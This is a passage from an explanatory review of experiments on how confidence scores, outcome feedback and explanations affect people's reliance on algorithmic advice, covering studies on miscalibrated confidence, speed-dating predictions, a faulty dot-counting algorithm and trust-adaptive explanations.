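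Before the test in this study, all participants practised on 20 cases with feedback, and the researchers then told them their own accuracy and the algorithm's over the last ten. Participants therefore already had a rough figure for the algorithm's overall quality, which makes the study relevant to what an explanation adds to a general assurance. The confidence scores still changed which predictions they followed, but there was no sign that the explanations did.

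Explanations may help more when they point to something people can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) analysed confidence and explanations together in a question-answering task and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, however, neither kind of explanation affected how confident people were in their decisions. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. In Cohen and colleagues' less conclusive puzzle study, probabilities also appeared to help people recover from the AI's errors more than written explanations did.

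### When the score is misleading

An algorithm's confidence score can be too high or too low. Suppose it gives a set of predictions a score of 90% but is right on only 60% of them. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone has good reason to defer to it, but loses 10 points of accuracy by doing so. If the score is 60% but the algorithm is right 90% of the time, the same person will keep their own answers and miss out on 20 points.

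Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied how people react to such scores in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about 26% of the puzzles.

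On eight puzzles, the confidence label fitted the advice, with right advice labelled high confidence or wrong advice labelled low confidence. On seven, the label was misleading, with right advice labelled low confidence or wrong advice labelled high confidence. The other five were labelled medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points over people's first answers when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

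The misleading confidence labels led people both to accept wrong advice and to reject correct advice. People who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for wrong advice when the label was high. Those who started with a wrong answer mostly accepted correct advice when the label was high and mostly rejected it when the label was low.

No group saw the advice without confidence labels, so how much the labels contributed to the 20-point gain is unknown. Much of it could have come from the advice itself, especially since people did so badly alone. Each combination of advice and label also appeared only on particular puzzles, which everyone solved in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap between 20 points and 2.

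The experiment also did not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. Every participant saw both accurate and misleading labels from the same AI. A high or low label matched whether the advice was correct only 8 times in 15, so nobody could use the labels reliably. The 20-point figure describes the cases where the label happened to match. Even a well-calibrated score will sometimes mislead, since one in ten predictions with a calibrated score of 90% is wrong. A fairer test would give one group calibrated scores, another group miscalibrated scores and a third group no scores.

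Participants rated advice as more useful when its confidence label was appropriate (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). The level of confidence made a larger difference, with average ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. People could therefore rate an algorithm that always reports high confidence as useful even if it is unreliable.

Overstating an AI's confidence can sometimes make people more accurate, as in a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that Fregosi and colleagues cite. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that people in that study also became more confident in their final decisions. An inflated score can help when people follow a good algorithm too rarely, much as an assurance does. It would do harm once people followed the algorithm as often as they should, or if the algorithm's quality declined.

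### Learning from outcomes

A confidence score is useful only to the extent that the algorithm estimates its own reliability accurately. Outcome feedback does not depend on that estimate, because it lets people see how often the algorithm is right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments with 800 and 711 online participants.

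Participants estimated, from 0% to 100%, how likely it was that two people who had met at a speed-dating event would both want a second date. They first judged 12 couples on their own, then judged the same couples again with predictions from a model that was about 79% accurate. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions in general, and others saw a chart of the factors that most influenced its prediction for the particular couple. Half of each group learned the actual outcome after each couple.

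The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of each kind of information when shown without the other. Each value is the midpoint of the reported confidence interval. The error is the distance between a person's final estimate and the outcome, so a negative effect is an improvement.

| Information | Weight of advice, first experiment | Weight of advice, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
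|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| General explanation | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Explanation of each prediction | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback made people give the model's advice significantly more weight in both experiments, but it reduced their errors significantly only in the first. That reduction was small, at 0.16 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.27). Explanations of each prediction had no significant effect on the weight people gave the advice or on their errors.

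If explanations and feedback both worked by convincing people that the model was good, each should have added less when the other was present. Ahn and colleagues predicted this but found no sign of it. The test was weak, however, because the explanations had so little effect that feedback could hardly have reduced it.

Feedback increased reliance more than accuracy partly because it made people's reactions more extreme. People with feedback overshot the model's estimate 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people without it. Someone who moved from 40% to 90% when the model gave 70%, for example, overshot. The share of estimates that moved away from the model's also rose, from 3% to almost 7%. People with feedback made more very small errors and more very large ones.

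Moving past the model's estimate can reduce the expected error on this measure. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, the expected error is 0.42 for an estimate of 70% and 0.30 for an estimate of 100%. This is consistent with the results, in which moving somewhat past the model still reduced errors and only moving much further increased them. The payment rule, however, used squared errors, which make the honest estimate of 70% the best one. Ahn and colleagues had not planned to use the unsquared measure, but they also checked their results with squared errors.

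Feedback also had a drawback over time. After people moved towards a model estimate that turned out to be worse than their own, they gave the model less weight on the next couple of estimates and made larger errors. One bad prediction is little evidence against a model that is right about four times in five, so these people were probably overreacting. Telling them the model's accuracy beforehand might have prepared them for an occasional bad prediction.

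Feedback and stated accuracy may both affect overall trust more than confidence scores do. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy both influenced trust more than its confidence did. This is compatible with the income experiment, where the scores mainly helped people choose which predictions to trust.

### A dot counter with a hidden fault

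Feedback might be more valuable when the algorithm has a fault that people can learn to correct. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) asked online participants to estimate the number of dots in 16 pictures, each with between 942 and 3,084 dots and a 60-second time limit. For each picture, people guessed, saw an algorithm's estimate and then guessed again.

The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas and scaled up the average to the whole picture. It always took these areas from the edges, while most of the dots were near the centre, so its estimates were much too low. The explanation described the method and marked the three areas on each picture. It did not mention the fault, but an attentive reader could work it out from this information. The feedback was the true number of dots, given after each round.

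The 1,263 participants in this part of the study received one, both or neither. The researchers measured distances on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into factors. A factor of 2 means a guess was half or double the number in question.

| What people received | Average distance from the algorithm's estimate | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
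| Explanation | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| Feedback | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Both | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |

Explanations and feedback both led people away from the faulty estimates, but only feedback brought them closer to the truth. People given both did not differ significantly from people given neither, and did clearly worse than people given only feedback.

Some of the harm came from a few unusually low guesses. About 6% of second guesses were below 100, including many zeros, and these were more common with the explanation. The logarithmic scale gives such guesses a lot of influence. When Biermann and colleagues excluded them, the explanation still reduced accuracy, but by much less (p = 0.047). They therefore conclude only that the explanation did not help.

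The explanation probably failed because it could show people that the estimate was too low but not by how much. Anyone who noticed the fault could have treated the algorithm's number as a minimum and guessed higher, but Biermann and colleagues found no evidence that people did this. In the explanation group, the algorithm's estimate was still more accurate than people's average first guess in 13 of the 16 rounds. Trusting the algorithm less was a reasonable response to the fault, but it meant relying more on their own guesses, which were usually worse.

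Feedback supplied the missing information by showing participants how far the algorithm's estimates were from the truth. If the algorithm estimated 900 dots and the picture contained 1,800, a participant could double the algorithm's next estimate. Seeing the answers also taught people how good their own guesses were, as practice on hard displays did for the Sydney students, and gave them a starting point for the next picture. Biermann and colleagues think this starting point was important because people with feedback were often remarkably close to the truth.

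That starting point alone could account for much of the improvement. Someone who answered 1,700 every time, without looking at the picture or the advice, would never be wrong by more than a factor of about 1.8, which is better than the average guess of people with no information. The feedback group may therefore have learned mainly what a typical answer looks like, and less about when to trust the algorithm. A group that received feedback but no advice would have separated these two effects, and Biermann and colleagues suggest adding one.

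In another part of the study, 302 people received both the explanation and feedback. The pictures alternated between dots concentrated in the centre and dots spread evenly, and the even spread made the algorithm's estimates accurate. People's guesses were closer to the algorithm's on the evenly spread pictures. Biermann and colleagues take this as evidence that people who can understand why an algorithm errs will go on using it where it works. But accurate guesses will be close to an accurate estimate even if people ignored it, so reliance on the algorithm may explain only part of the result. No group saw the alternating pictures with only feedback, so the explanation's contribution is unknown.

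Feedback is also often unavailable. Biermann and colleagues note that some decisions are made only once and that others have unclear or delayed consequences. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. They recommend providing quick feedback where possible. They also point out that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law discussed training and explanations as aids to human oversight but did not mention feedback.

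### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

Explanations can also supplement scores and feedback. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave all participants confidence scores and outcome feedback, then tested whether it helped to show explanations only when a person's trust was very low or very high.

Online participants answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. The AI was right 71% of the time and gave calibrated confidence scores, except that some of the science participants had an overconfident AI that was right 64% of the time. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

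These ratings predicted whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers therefore showed an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was 4 or lower. When trust was above 8, they showed a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote both kinds in advance. Other groups saw explanations on every problem or not at all.

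Srinivasan and Thomason measure inappropriate reliance by adding the share of correct advice that people reject to the share of wrong advice that they accept. Subtracting this sum from 100% gives discrimination, so when inappropriate reliance falls, discrimination rises by the same amount. They calculate inappropriate reliance only for problems on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

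When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. The largest reduction in inappropriate reliance (38%) and the largest improvement in accuracy (20%) therefore come from separate experiments. Both apply only to cases where the person and the AI had disagreed and trust was very low or very high. The gains were smaller across all disagreements.

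Showing an explanation with every prediction worked less well. Supporting explanations made doctors less accurate when shown every time, and people who always saw counter-explanations may have stopped reading them carefully. This could help explain why so many other experiments, which also explained every prediction, found no benefit.

The gains may not have come entirely from the reasons in the explanations. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so they also had more time to think. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before its answer, did not help. The groups also had only 20 or 30 people each, and people with persistently low or high trust contributed more of the decisions in the main comparisons.

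The method also worked when the researchers repeated the science task with a real AI, the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people per group. When people disagreed with the AI and their trust in it was very low or very high, their accuracy was 67.8% with the adapted explanations and 58.4% without them. Inappropriate reliance was 68.2% with the explanations and 83.5% without them, so discrimination was 31.8 points with them and 16.5 without.

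The main obstacle outside an experiment is knowing how much someone trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason used people's own ratings of their trust after every problem. They also tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. The best estimates correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.51). None was good at identifying moments of very low or very high trust, with F1 scores of 0.50 or less, where 1 is perfect. These estimates used the correct answer to each past problem, which is often unknown in real work, so estimating trust there would probably be harder.

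An application could occasionally ask users to rate their trust in the AI, but busy people might ignore the question or answer carelessly. Even an honest rating does not show whether the trust is misplaced, since a trust level of 9 is reasonable if the AI is far more accurate than the user. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare trust with the AI's actual reliability. They also warn that a system that tracks trust could manipulate people, and recommend telling users about the tracking.
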